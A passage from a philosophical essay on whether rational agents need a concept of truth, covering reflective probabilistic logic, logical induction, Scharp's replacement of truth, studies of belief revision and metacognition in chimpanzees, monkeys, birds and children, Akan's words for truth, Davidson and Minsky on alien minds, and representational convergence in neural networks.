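These agents are odd in other ways. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that such an agent must give zero credence to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a version of the principle stated in its own language. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that the agent gives all its credence to interpretations of arithmetic that contain extra numbers, larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence S gives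 an idea of why. If the agent's credence in S is slightly below 0.3, but closer to 0.3 than any ordinary fraction is, the difference can only be something like one divided by an infinite number.

Accurate credences about itself don't guarantee that an agent chooses well, either. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* imagines a sentence like S with 0.1 in place of 0.3. One act yields 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, while another always yields 5. The agent's credence in the sentence is 0.1, so the first act looks worth 9. But the principle allows the agent to be certain that it will take the second act and to think that the sentence would probably be true if it took the first, so it takes the second and gets 5.

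Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* uses a truth predicate to keep exact introspection. Its principle is roughly that if it is true that an agent has a certain credence, the agent is certain that this is true. She combines this with the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea that "true" applies only to sentences whose truth we can ultimately settle by starting from sentences about other things. The claim that the agent's credence in G is less than 1 never gets settled this way, so the principle requires nothing of the agent here. The drawback is that some sentences get only a range of credences. A truth predicate can therefore help an agent describe its own opinions as well as other people's.

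### Trusting one's later self

Christiano and his co-authors proved that certain credences exist, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a program that computes credences with similar properties. The paper starts from a problem with ordinary Bayesian reasoners. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, that fact follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that obeys the laws of probability must therefore be at least as confident of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated the digit. Real reasoners are uncertain about such facts and can learn more about them by thinking.

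Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credence in a claim as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. At a credence of 0.5, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The prices change each day as a slow process proves new theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

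Many desirable properties follow from this one condition. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the inductor learns to give each of them about a 10 percent chance of being 7. If it kept giving 30 percent, a trader could keep selling it shares that pay out when the digit is 7, and profit in the long run.

The inductor also learns what its own credences are. Suppose that each day it considers a new sentence equivalent to "today's price of this sentence is below 30 cents". If the price were well below 30 cents, a trader could profit by buying, since the sentence would be true and pay a dollar. If the price were well above 30 cents, the sentence would be false, so a trader could profit by selling. Over time, the prices therefore approach 30 cents. Traders can't exploit the small remaining difference because the definition requires their orders to change gradually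 with the price, so they can't switch from buying to selling exactly at 30 cents.

Over time, the inductor also comes to trust its later credences more than its present ones. Roughly, if it supposes that it will be more than 80 percent confident of a theorem next year, its present credence in the theorem, on that supposition, is at least about 80 percent. Such an agent treats its present opinion as something that further thought may correct. This brings it closer to the appearance–reality distinction than the robot that compared a gauge with a door, because it tracks mismatches between the facts and its own credences.

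An agent can consider whether it may be wrong about a theorem without using a truth predicate. It needs one sentence for the theorem and another for its credence in the theorem. It would need a truth predicate to say that nine tenths of all the claims it gives 90 percent credence are true. If those claims were all of a simple kind, such as whether a program has printed a 7 by its hundredth step, a partial truth predicate that arithmetic can define would be enough.

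Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their program is impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't select which questions to work on, and its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear. The result shows that self-trust of this kind is consistent and computable, but not that agents with limited time will have it.

### Replacing truth

Every method so far restricts the ordinary use of "true" or replaces it with something else. Kevin Scharp, an American philosopher, argued in *Replacing Truth* (2013) that this is because our concept is defective. He thinks that anyone who has it is committed to two rules:

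- If p, then the claim that p is true.
- If the claim that p is true, then p.

The liar sentence shows that the two rules together lead to a contradiction. Scharp proposes splitting truth into two concepts, as physicists had to split Newton's concept of mass after Einstein. *Ascending truth* always obeys the first rule and *descending truth* always obeys the second, but neither always obeys both.

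Let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, the second rule would give us D, so D would not be descending true. So D is not descending true. This is what D says, so we can assert D, and by the first rule D is ascending true. The contradiction would return only if we could also infer that D is descending true, and nothing allows this.

An ordinary claim, such as one about a red van, is ascending true if and only if it is descending true. The juror would notice a difference only in how she reasoned. When she trusts the witness and works out from the transcript that there was a red van, she relies on descending truth. She would be relying on ascending truth if she had checked every claim herself and concluded that all the testimony was true. People use the word "true" for both concepts and rarely need to separate them.

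If Scharp is right, not every sufficiently rational agent needs our concept of truth. A more careful agent might never have had it, or might have given it up on discovering the liar paradox. Many philosophers reject his diagnosis because they think our concept never included both rules without restriction, or that we should change logic instead. But even on Scharp's view, an agent that wants to endorse testimony it hasn't read needs some concept that takes it from "everything she said is true" to the particular claims. Descending truth does this as well as our concept does, and it is consistent. So an agent that wants to do these jobs needs concepts suited to them, but those concepts don't have to match any word in English.

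## Evidence from animals, children and languages

The agents in these proofs are imaginary, but psychologists can test animals and young children, who reason with little or no language, to see which of the four requirements they meet. Subjects can usually pass a test in several ways, some much simpler than the one the researchers are interested in. A result therefore means little until we know which simpler ways the experiment's design rules out.

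### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Chimpanzees track where food is, but whether they also have truth-evaluable beliefs depends partly on how they use evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary conflicting clues about which of two boxes held food. Each animal chose a box after getting a clue that favoured one of them, then chose again after getting a clue that favoured the other.

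In one experiment, the strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane, and the weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook the box. In another, the rattle was the strong clue and a trail of food was the weak one. In both, the chimpanzees switched boxes much more often when the weak clue came first. The researchers compared five models of these choices, which the data archive of *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) describes:

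| Model | What the second choice depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Rational choice | both clues added together |
| Perseveration | the first clue only |
| Recency | the second clue only |
| Cue salience | the stronger clue only |
| Null | neither clue |

The results count against perseveration and recency as explanations. But these experiments can't show much about weighing evidence, because an animal that adds up the clues will prefer the same box as one that notices only the stronger clue. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko (2025) in *The evolution of rationality* that many other animals would probably pass these tests.

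The later experiments were harder. In one, the chimpanzees had a strong clue for one box, a weak clue for another and none for a third. When the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, they mostly chose the one with the weak clue, so they had not ignored the weak clue. In another, hearing the same piece of food rattle again had less effect on them than hearing a second piece drop into the box. They may have recognised that the repeated rattle gave them no new evidence, though a second drop could also have made the box seem to hold more food.

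In the most demanding experiment, the researchers undermined a clue that an animal had already followed. For example, a trail of food led to one box, but the chimpanzee chose the other because it rattled. The experimenter then took out of the rattling box either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't have. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass before the experimenter revealed either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. According to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, the 22 chimpanzees switched significantly more often after the stone or the picture, and the effect was similar in both versions. The abstract gives a sample of 15 for the first two experiments. Engelmann told Krywko that 20 animals took part in all five, and that about 18 followed the expected pattern.

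To check whether the chimpanzees were just avoiding boxes with stones in them, the researchers also showed animals the stone or the picture without any earlier clue, and fitted a model in which only the reaction to these objects mattered. They report that the chimpanzees behaved as the rational model predicts, and conclude that the animals reflect on their evidence.

A chimpanzee could also pass by reasoning about stones. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box, one box in ten also contains a stone, and a box rattles if and only if it contains food or a stone. A rattling box then contains the food with a probability of about 0.91, which outweighs a faint trail leading to the other box. If a stone comes out of the rattling box, the box would have rattled with or without food, so the probability falls back to 0.5 and the trail makes the other box the better choice. A leaf would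 not change the probability, because leaves don't make a box rattle. All these probabilities are about boxes and their contents, so an animal could do the equivalent of this calculation without thinking about its own beliefs.

*Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* separates evidence about how things are from evidence about how good one's other evidence is. The stone is evidence of both kinds, so it is hard to tell whether the chimpanzees were reflecting. In *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann told Scientific American that the chimpanzees' behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved in the study, mostly agrees but leaves open how an animal without language could represent a claim. He thinks it might do so in pictures.

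The result strengthens the case for belief even if the simpler explanation is correct. The amoeba had a fixed response to acid, whereas a chimpanzee's response to a rattle depends on what else the chimpanzee knows. Other animals may be less flexible. *Nonverbal Rationality?* reports that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs respond to unreliability, but not selectively.

### Noticing a mismatch

Much of the evidence on whether animals and infants distinguish appearance from reality comes from experiments on surprise. In a 1992 study, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a doll on a small stage. A screen hid the doll, and a hand added a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Marc Hauser and his colleagues got a similar result in 1996 with wild rhesus monkeys and aubergines. The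 philosopher Adina Roskies has used such experiments against Davidson's claim that surprise of the relevant kind requires language.

There are at least two simpler explanations. Infants may look longer at one doll because they saw one doll first and prefer what is familiar. Or they may keep a record of each hidden object and look longer when the records don't match the scene, without thinking that they were wrong. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in a decade of large joint studies, only some infant findings have replicated well.

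In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson surprised eleven-month-olds by showing them a ball that seemed to roll through a wall, or a toy that seemed to hover in the air. The infants tended to bang the ball and drop the toy, as if testing what was odd about each. This is a sensible way to learn, but they were investigating the toys rather than their own expectations. Someone who thinks "I was wrong" can also go back to look for the point where they went wrong, as the lost scout did.

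Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment came closer to testing whether animals monitor themselves. He showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, either let them choose between a memory test and a guaranteed but less preferred reward or made them take the test. They declined the test more often after long delays, as *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* recounts, and were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take.

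After equally long delays, the monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take. Having learned that long delays go with failure would not explain this. They also chose before they saw the test pictures, so they couldn't have been reacting to a test that looked hard. Something about the state of their memory must have guided the choice. Later studies, including *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, found the same pattern with other kinds of memory.

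Even so, a weak memory could lead a monkey to decline the test without the monkey thinking about its memory, just as low fuel can turn on a car's warning light. As *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes, the mechanism is still controversial. Also, a monkey that declines has at most registered that it doesn't know the answer, not that it has made a mistake.

In 2009, the psychologist Carla Krachun and her colleagues tested whether chimpanzees can distinguish appearance from reality. They put a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Some chimpanzees still chose the large grape. These chimpanzees had not just learned to pick whichever grape looked smaller, because all of them failed a separate test of that rule. But they may have remembered where the large grape was and ignored how it looked. This requires an animal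 to rely on memory over sight, but not to think that what it sees is misleading.

*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* describes behaviour that is harder to explain in these ways. When old and new evidence conflicted and were equally strong, apes and young children looked for more information instead of going with the latest clue. They first checked the place where they had previously believed the reward to be. If they had been unsure only about the new clue, one would expect them to check that one first. They seem to have treated their earlier belief as something that could be wrong, although an animal with two conflicting memories about the food might behave the same way if it knew how to look again.

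These studies suggest that the ability to draw the distinction comes in degrees. Surprise requires an expectation, and declining a test requires a signal that varies with the quality of a memory. To think that it was wrong, a creature has to connect the two by treating the failed expectation as a state of its own that could fail again. Double-checking is the best evidence that apes can do this.

### Mistakes in other minds

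An animal might understand error in others before it understands its own. Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues tested this in 2016 by tracking the gaze of about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched videos. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes one in which a person in a gorilla costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The man leaves, and the "gorilla" runs away. The man then comes back and walks towards a point between the haystacks.

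Of the 29 apes that looked at either haystack, most looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find the "gorilla". The apes knew that both haystacks were empty, so they weren't just looking where they themselves expected it to be. But they could have succeeded by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and his colleagues acknowledge this, and Bugnyar points out that the same is true of infants in similar tests.

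In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and others tried to exclude such rules. They first let apes handle a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. For some apes it was opaque, while others could see through it from close up. Both groups then watched the same video, in which a man stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. The apes whose barrier had been opaque were more likely to expect him to search where the object had been. Because the video was the same, no rule about the man's visible behaviour explains the difference. However, the apes may have worked out only what he could see, and then applied the rule about where people search.

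In another test, reported in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, apes helped a person differently depending on whether his belief about an object's location was true or false. This is better evidence than gaze in one respect, because the apes had to act. But they might only have distinguished someone who had seen the object move from someone who hadn't.

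The infant studies that inspired these experiments now look less secure. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a preprint from the ManyBabies network of laboratories, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months old and 703 adults. They measured whether participants looked in different places when anticipating the actions of someone who knew where an object was and someone who didn't. Adults did, but toddlers did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions based on a person's goal.

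The study did not test false belief, and it is unclear whether the toddlers were unable to tell knowledge from ignorance or the method failed to detect that they could. But if a toddler's gaze reveals a grasp of false belief, it should also reveal a grasp of this simpler distinction. The apes' gaze test uses the same method, so the result also makes the apes' success harder to interpret.

An animal might predict how someone will act on a false belief without understanding falsity. Mascaro and Morin (2015) point out in *Epistemology for Beginners* that if Maxi believes there is chocolate in the cupboard, we can predict that he will look there whether or not he is right. An ape making the same prediction would need to know what Maxi believes, but it wouldn't need to judge the belief false.

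Chimpanzees sometimes treat another animal's choice as a reason to change their own. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a further experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box to the subject's. The subject could see whether the competitor had looked at any evidence, but not what the evidence was. The subject switched more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the subject did, though the effect was only just significant. The chimpanzees may have compared the grounds for the two opinions, or may have learned to follow whoever has looked inside.

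### One possibility or several

To think that it may be wrong, an agent has to take seriously a possibility that it doesn't currently accept. Psychologists have looked for this ability in tests of reasoning by elimination. When someone hides food in one of two cups and shows that one is empty, many animals choose the other. They may be inferring "A or B; not A; so B", or they may just be avoiding the empty cup. In one of Mascaro and Morin's studies, 11 of 13 two-year-olds chose the right box when told which one was empty. Mascaro and Morin warn that a child could do this without making this inference, by lowering her estimated probability for the empty box to 0 and leaving the other at 0.5.

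Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggest another way of succeeding without considering alternatives. A child might imagine the food in one cup and treat this guess as a fact. If that cup is empty, she guesses again. She never thinks that the food may be in cup A and may be in cup B.

In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Carey designed a four-cup task that helps to separate these strategies. The experimenter hides one reward in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the remaining pair has only an even chance of containing one.

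| Strategy | Chance of choosing the certain cup |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid the empty cup and pick any other | 33 percent |
| Guess one cup in each pair and treat both guesses as facts | 50 percent |
| Recognise that either cup in the second pair may be empty | 100 percent |

Children aged three to five chose the certain cup more often than they would have if they were only avoiding empty cups, but children aged two and a half did not. An average somewhat above 50 percent could still come from many children guessing and a few understanding.

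Griffin, a grey parrot, did very well in this task in a 2019 study by Irene Pepperberg, Carey and others. He is a single bird with decades of training, so the result is better evidence of what a parrot can learn than of what parrots ordinarily do. In 2021 Stephen Ferrigno and his colleagues reported that olive baboons could also make the whole inference, rather than only avoid what they knew to be empty. Repeated trials might have taught the baboons to choose the cup beside an empty one, and researchers can test this by looking at the earliest trials.

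In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees pick one of two cups, then offered to exchange it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. To test whether the animals were just reacting to not having seen the food, Jones and Call blocked the view every time, varied only the number of possible hiding places, and found the same effect. The chimpanzees also changed their choices appropriately when they learned what was in the other cup.

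If the chimpanzees had treated their guesses as facts, they would have had no reason to give them up. They must have been less confident in their guesses than in what they knew, but having low confidence that the food is in one cup isn't the same as thinking that it may be in the other.

Preparing for two outcomes at once is better evidence of that thought. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf dropped rewards into a forked tube. Most four-year-olds held a hand under each exit from the start, while two-year-olds and apes usually covered only one. Covering both takes some coordination as well as foresight. Engelmann and his colleagues later gave chimpanzees two pieces of food to protect from a human thief. The chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when the thief might take either than when they could tell which one he would take. They may have represented two possible thefts,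 or felt a threat to each piece separately. Apes therefore seem to do more than guess, but no one has shown that they have a general idea of what might be the case.

### Crows, parrots and apes

If very different brains have evolved similar ways of reasoning, those ways may be useful to many kinds of mind. The crow family is the usual example. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, compared with nearly 400 for a chimpanzee's, and lacks the six-layered cortex on which primate reasoning depends. Yet ravens have passed versions of the two-cup task. Bugnyar mentions evidence that ravens and scrub jays take account of what others see, know and want, and suggests that parts of this ability evolved independently.

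In one of the studies he has in mind, ravens learned to look into a neighbouring room through a peephole. Later, when the peephole was open and they heard recordings of another raven, they guarded their hidden food as if the other bird could see them. No other raven was in view, so they weren't reacting to a competitor's gaze. They may have understood that a bird at the peephole could see them, or just learned to associate open peepholes with contact between rooms.

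The case for convergence is strongest for abilities that the common ancestor lacked. Learning from failed expectations probably isn't one of them, because fish and many other animals do it. Ravens and apes may have evolved their more flexible reasoning from such shared abilities, in which case it evolved less independently than one would expect from their different brains. They also face similar problems, such as finding hidden food and dealing with thieves. And researchers often adapted tests designed for apes or children to birds, so they were more likely to discover shared abilities than abilities that only birds have.

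Weighing evidence and reasoning by elimination may have evolved independently only two or three times among the animals studied. Chimpanzees, baboons, rhesus monkeys and children are all primates, and may have inherited a common ability from one ancestor. Crows and parrots add one or two further cases at most. This is some evidence that natural selection favours these abilities in animals that need to find food in many places, but not that it favours a general notion of truth, which nobody has found in any of these animals.

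### What children understand by "not true"

Children start playing with falsehood early. Mascaro and Morin quote an observation of a 21-month-old who pointed at a cup of milk, called it beer, laughed and added "Beer no!" Three-year-olds tell speakers they are wrong. Yet children under five have trouble remembering false statements and may keep trusting someone who has misled them ten times in a row.

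Three explanations are possible. Children may take "not true" to mean something like "not worth listening to". They may have an idea of falsity but not realise that beliefs and statements can be false. Or they may understand falsity and simply be too trusting. To decide between these, Mascaro and Morin pretended to hide a coin in one of two boxes. A puppet said, for example, that the coin was in the white box, and the experimenter commented on this claim before asking the child where the coin was.

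| Age | What the experimenter said | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | the puppet's claim is "not true" | 3 of 13 chose the other box |
| Three | the puppet's claim is "not true" | 23 of 32 chose the other box |
| Three | the puppet's claim is "true" | 16 of 17 chose the puppet's box |
| Three | the puppet is "mistaken" in what it says | 86 percent correct |
| Three | the puppet is "mistaken" in what it believes | 75 percent correct |
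| Four | a second puppet is mistaken in thinking the first is mistaken | 73 percent correct |
| Five | a second puppet is mistaken in thinking the first is mistaken | 96 percent correct |

Most of the three-year-olds used the false claim to work out where the coin was. If they had taken "not true" to mean "not worth listening to", they would have chosen at random. Only 5 of the 32 passed a standard false-belief task, so children seem to understand that a claim is false before they can predict what a mistaken person will do.

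To test whether children took "mistaken" to mean that the puppet had failed to reach the coin, Mascaro and Morin also repeated the experiments with puppets that didn't reach for a box. The children still succeeded. But they may have followed a still simpler rule of starting with the box that the first puppet named and switching every time someone is mistaken. This always gives the right answer with two boxes but wouldn't with three, because if a puppet is mistaken about one box, the coin could be in either of the other two. A child who understood this would know that she couldn't yet tell where the coin was.

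These tasks also don't require the general use of "true" that helped the juror with the testimony she had missed, because the children always heard the claim before judging it. To discount an unreliable speaker in advance, a child has to apply something like "whatever she says is false" to claims the child hasn't heard yet, and children under five often fail to do this. Mascaro and Morin attribute the failure to trust rather than a missing concept, which is plausible because small children depend on what a few adults tell them. But until a study separates the two explanations, the evidence shows that three-year-olds can treat a particular claim as false, not that they have a truth predicate.

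### Words for "true"

Adults everywhere may have such a predicate. The linguists Cliff Goddard and Anna Wierzbicka list "true" among about 65 simple meanings that they think every language can express. They accept a word, part of a word or a phrase as expressing a meaning, even if it has other meanings too. If they are right, no human community is like Asay's physicists, who have no way of calling a claim true.

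The evidence comes from detailed studies of a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. A linguist who expects to find an equivalent of "true" may also accept a word that means "honest", "straight" or "certain". Even if every language had a word for "true", that might reflect how human brains work, or what people need in conversation, rather than what rationality requires.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued that in his own language, Akan, the word usually translated as "truth", *nokware*, means truthfulness, a virtue of speakers. To say that a claim is true, Akan speakers say *ɛte saa*, "it is so". They express "fact" as "what is so". The idea that a claim is true if it corresponds to a fact therefore translates into Akan as roughly "it is so if it is so". Wiredu concluded that the problem of how truth is related to fact arises only in languages like English, which have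 separate words for the two.

This doesn't deprive Akan speakers of anything a rational agent needs. They can still ask how words can be about rivers or vans. They can also distinguish sincerity from being right, because a person can have *nokware* and still say what is not so. Price's speakers, who had only two standards, could not make that distinction. "It is so" works much like a prosentence, and an Akan-speaking juror who missed half the testimony can use it to endorse everything the witness said.

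## Shared logic and shared concepts across minds

Akan and English speakers can follow each other's arguments, but they belong to the same species, so this shows little about minds with a different origin. Because nobody has met such a mind, the evidence consists of philosophers' arguments about which minds are possible, one search through simple computing machines, and a growing number of comparisons between neural networks.

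### Beings who reason by other laws

In 1893 Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Some logicians of his time held that logic describes how people think, and on their view we could only note that one set of laws holds for these beings and another for us. Frege thought we should call the beings mad. For him the laws of logic are laws of truth, and nobody's habits of thought can change them. He thought we could suppose that some beings deny that every object is identical with itself, but not that they are right to deny it.

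On this view, logic applies to every thinker as arithmetic applies to every shopkeeper. Someone who reasons badly is still a thinker, just as a shopkeeper who adds badly loses money but is still a shopkeeper. Whether beings who rejected most of our logic would be thinking at all is a separate question.

Such beings are hard to describe in detail. Suppose we translate an alien word, "tok", as "and". On a warm, wet day the aliens assert "it is raining tok it is cold", but they refuse to conclude that it is cold. It is much more likely that "tok" means "or" than that the aliens reject a basic law of logic. Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that Quine made this a maxim, advising translators to treat startlingly false assertions as a sign of hidden differences in language.

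Davidson turned the maxim into a general argument:

1. As in Davidson's argument about the concept of belief, any belief requires a background of others.
2. An interpreter who starts from nothing has two unknowns, what the speaker means and what he believes. If he says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word probably concerns rabbits, but only if he believes that a rabbit is there.
3. She can solve for one unknown only by fixing the other. So she has to assume that the speaker mostly believes what she would believe in his place, and that he reasons much as she does.
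4. So anyone she can interpret will turn out to be largely rational and largely right, by her standards.

Davidson concluded that we could never have good reason to regard something as a thinker whose beliefs mostly diverged from ours.

Psychologists have found plenty of bad reasoning in people, but this is weaker evidence against Davidson than it seems. In one experiment, subjects see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, C, 5 and 4. Subjects must choose which cards to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. They should choose E and 4, but many choose E and 5. Ludwig points out that psychologists can recognise such mistakes only because they already take the subjects to be largely reasonable. To call this choice a mistake, they must assume that the subjects understand the cards, the rule and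 the task.

### Limits on minds or on interpreters

Davidson's argument is about what an interpreter could recognise. It sets a limit on minds themselves only with the added premise that any mind can be interpreted. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, finds this premise throughout Davidson's work. Davidson thought of beliefs as items in a theory that one person constructs to make sense of another, and he held that an interpreter who knew everything about a speaker's behaviour and circumstances could find out everything the speaker believes. Someone who thinks of beliefs as inner states, which may or may not show in behaviour, has no reason to accept this. Ellis doesn't claim that the premise is false, but finds little support for it in Davidson's writings, and that support already appeals to interpretation.

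The argument has one part about coherence and another about truth, and I think only the first holds without the premise. If a creature's states never combined to produce sensible action, there would be little reason to call them beliefs, whether or not anyone tried to interpret them. The part about truth seems to show only a limit on what an interpreter can recognize. A creature could have coherent beliefs that were mostly false, although it would probably not live long. It could also have mostly true beliefs about things for which we have no concepts. Such beliefs would differ from ours without contradicting them, and we might fail to find them.

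It is also possible to learn about a strange agent without interpreting it. The questioner who worked out the door's probability from a robot's first moves only had to know that the robot was reliable and that she could give it goals. She did not assume that it reasoned as people do.

### A common core of logic

The philosopher Robert Hanna argued in *Rationality and Logic* (2006) that all rational animals share an inborn logical faculty, somewhat like the inborn language faculty that many linguists think all humans have. The faculty contains what he called a protologic, a set of basic principles that people use to construct and assess every other system of logic. Part of his case is that explaining or defending a logic requires reasoning, which already uses some logic.

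This shows that everyone who assesses logics uses some logic, but not that everyone uses the same one. Hanna also counts animals as rational only if they can think about what must be so and what they ought to do. His claim may therefore not cover an agent that is rational only in the sense of being coherent or successful.

Christopher Cherniak argued in 1986 that agents need much less. His *minimal rationality* requires an agent to make some of the useful inferences open to it, but not any particular ones. No physical agent can achieve perfect consistency. A truth table for checking 138 independent beliefs would have about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows, and Cherniak calculated that a computer which checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need longer than the age of the universe. He also imagined people who find our hardest proofs obvious and struggle with our easiest steps.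 If such people are possible, there is no set of simple inferences that every thinker must make.

Ludwig doubts that there could be thinkers who find complicated inferences easy but miss simple ones. The complicated inferences involve our concepts, so these thinkers must have those concepts. But we wouldn't credit someone with the concept of "and" if she couldn't see that "it is raining and it is cold" implies that it is raining. This is a good reply, but it supports only the conclusion that thinkers who share a concept must share the simplest inferences that go with it. It doesn't establish anything about thinkers who have few of our concepts.

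It also doesn't follow that all thinkers must accept all of classical logic, because logicians have developed coherent alternatives. One is *intuitionistic* logic, which doesn't assume that every claim is either true or false. The difference shows in a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, then x is an example, since √2 is irrational. If x is irrational, then x raised to the power √2 is an example, since it equals 2. A classical mathematician accepts this proof, but an intuitionist objects that it doesn't establish which case holds.

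*Paraconsistent* logics go further and allow some contradictions without allowing everything to follow from them. In the version the philosopher Graham Priest defends, a claim can be both true and false. This makes the inference that animals seem to make in the two-cup task, "A or B; not A; so B", invalid, because if A is both true and false, both premises are true even when B is false and not true. Priest would still use the inference in the two-cup task, because he doesn't expect contradictions there.

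These logics show that a careful thinker can reject laws that most people find obvious, but there may still be a smaller core that every thinker shares. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, proposed in 1978 that at least one principle is beyond revision: not every claim is both true and false. We have a practical reason to expect any agent to conform to this principle. An agent that accepted every claim would believe that the food is in the left cup, that it isn't, and that it is in the right cup, so its beliefs would give it no reason to reach for one cup over the other.

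People can disagree about logic without disagreeing about truth. Intuitionists can accept the truth schema, and Priest can accept it even for the liar sentence, which he takes to be both true and false. Beings with a different logic could therefore have our concept of truth, at least if deflationists are right that the concept contains little more than the schema.

### Minsky's small machines

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave a different reason to expect agreement. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985), he argued that some ideas are so much simpler than their rivals that almost any search will find them first.

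Minsky's evidence was an experiment with Turing machines, very simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a list of rules. He listed the possible sets of rules one by one and, with his student Daniel Bobrow, observed the first few thousand machines. Some stopped at once. Many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. All the machines that did anything interesting repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which Minsky regarded as a form of counting. He thought that any process similar but not identical to counting would be far more complicated, so an evolving mind would find counting long before the alternative.

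He supported this by trying to change arithmetic slightly. If we leave out the number 4, we have to call 2 + 2 something else, and we end up with the old numbers under new names. If we make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 is zero and 4 + 5 = 3. Minsky called such systems useless for keeping track of real things. This is too strong, since people use one whenever they work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, but he is right that arithmetic can't be changed only slightly.

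The search supports a modest conclusion, and Minsky himself called his arguments "very weak". The machines counted, but they didn't add, compare numbers or prove anything. The order of the machines also depends on how one writes the rules, just as the worlds that are most probable under AIXI depend on the choice of programming language. Turing's rules already use separate symbols in a row, which suit counting well. Evolution starts from chemistry and nerve cells, and it keeps what helps an animal rather than what interests mathematicians.

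Minsky suspected that the ideas of object, cause and goal are as hard to avoid as arithmetic, but he worked out only the case of arithmetic. He didn't list truth, and the closest he came was the claim that aliens must be able to treat their own thoughts as things, because otherwise they couldn't reason about the results of earlier reasoning. An agent with this ability could then ask whether one of its thoughts was right. Minsky's support for the claim comes mostly from the grammar of human languages, in which one clause can serve as part of another, so it is a guess about aliens based on one species.

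### Comparing two networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are like shadows of an ideal reality.

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The numbers in two networks can't be compared directly, because the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other. Researchers instead compare which items each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each captioned picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision network's embeddings and the ten nearest captions in a language network's. The score is the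 average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. It would be about 0.01 for unrelated networks and 1 if the lists always matched.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, which means that even the best pairs shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

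They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also proved a result about an idealised world. Some networks learn to judge two observations a and b as similar in proportion to

> log( P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ),

where P(a and b) is the probability that they occur close together. If a and b occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the value is log 4. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and that no two events produce the same ones. Then pictures and sentences have the same probabilities, and a network trained on either will learn the same similarities.

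Real pictures and sentences don't correspond like this. Huh and colleagues ask how a sentence could convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, or how a picture could convey the belief in freedom of speech.

### How much of the agreement is real

Some similarity measures score larger networks higher even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Chance similarities add up as embeddings get longer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score.

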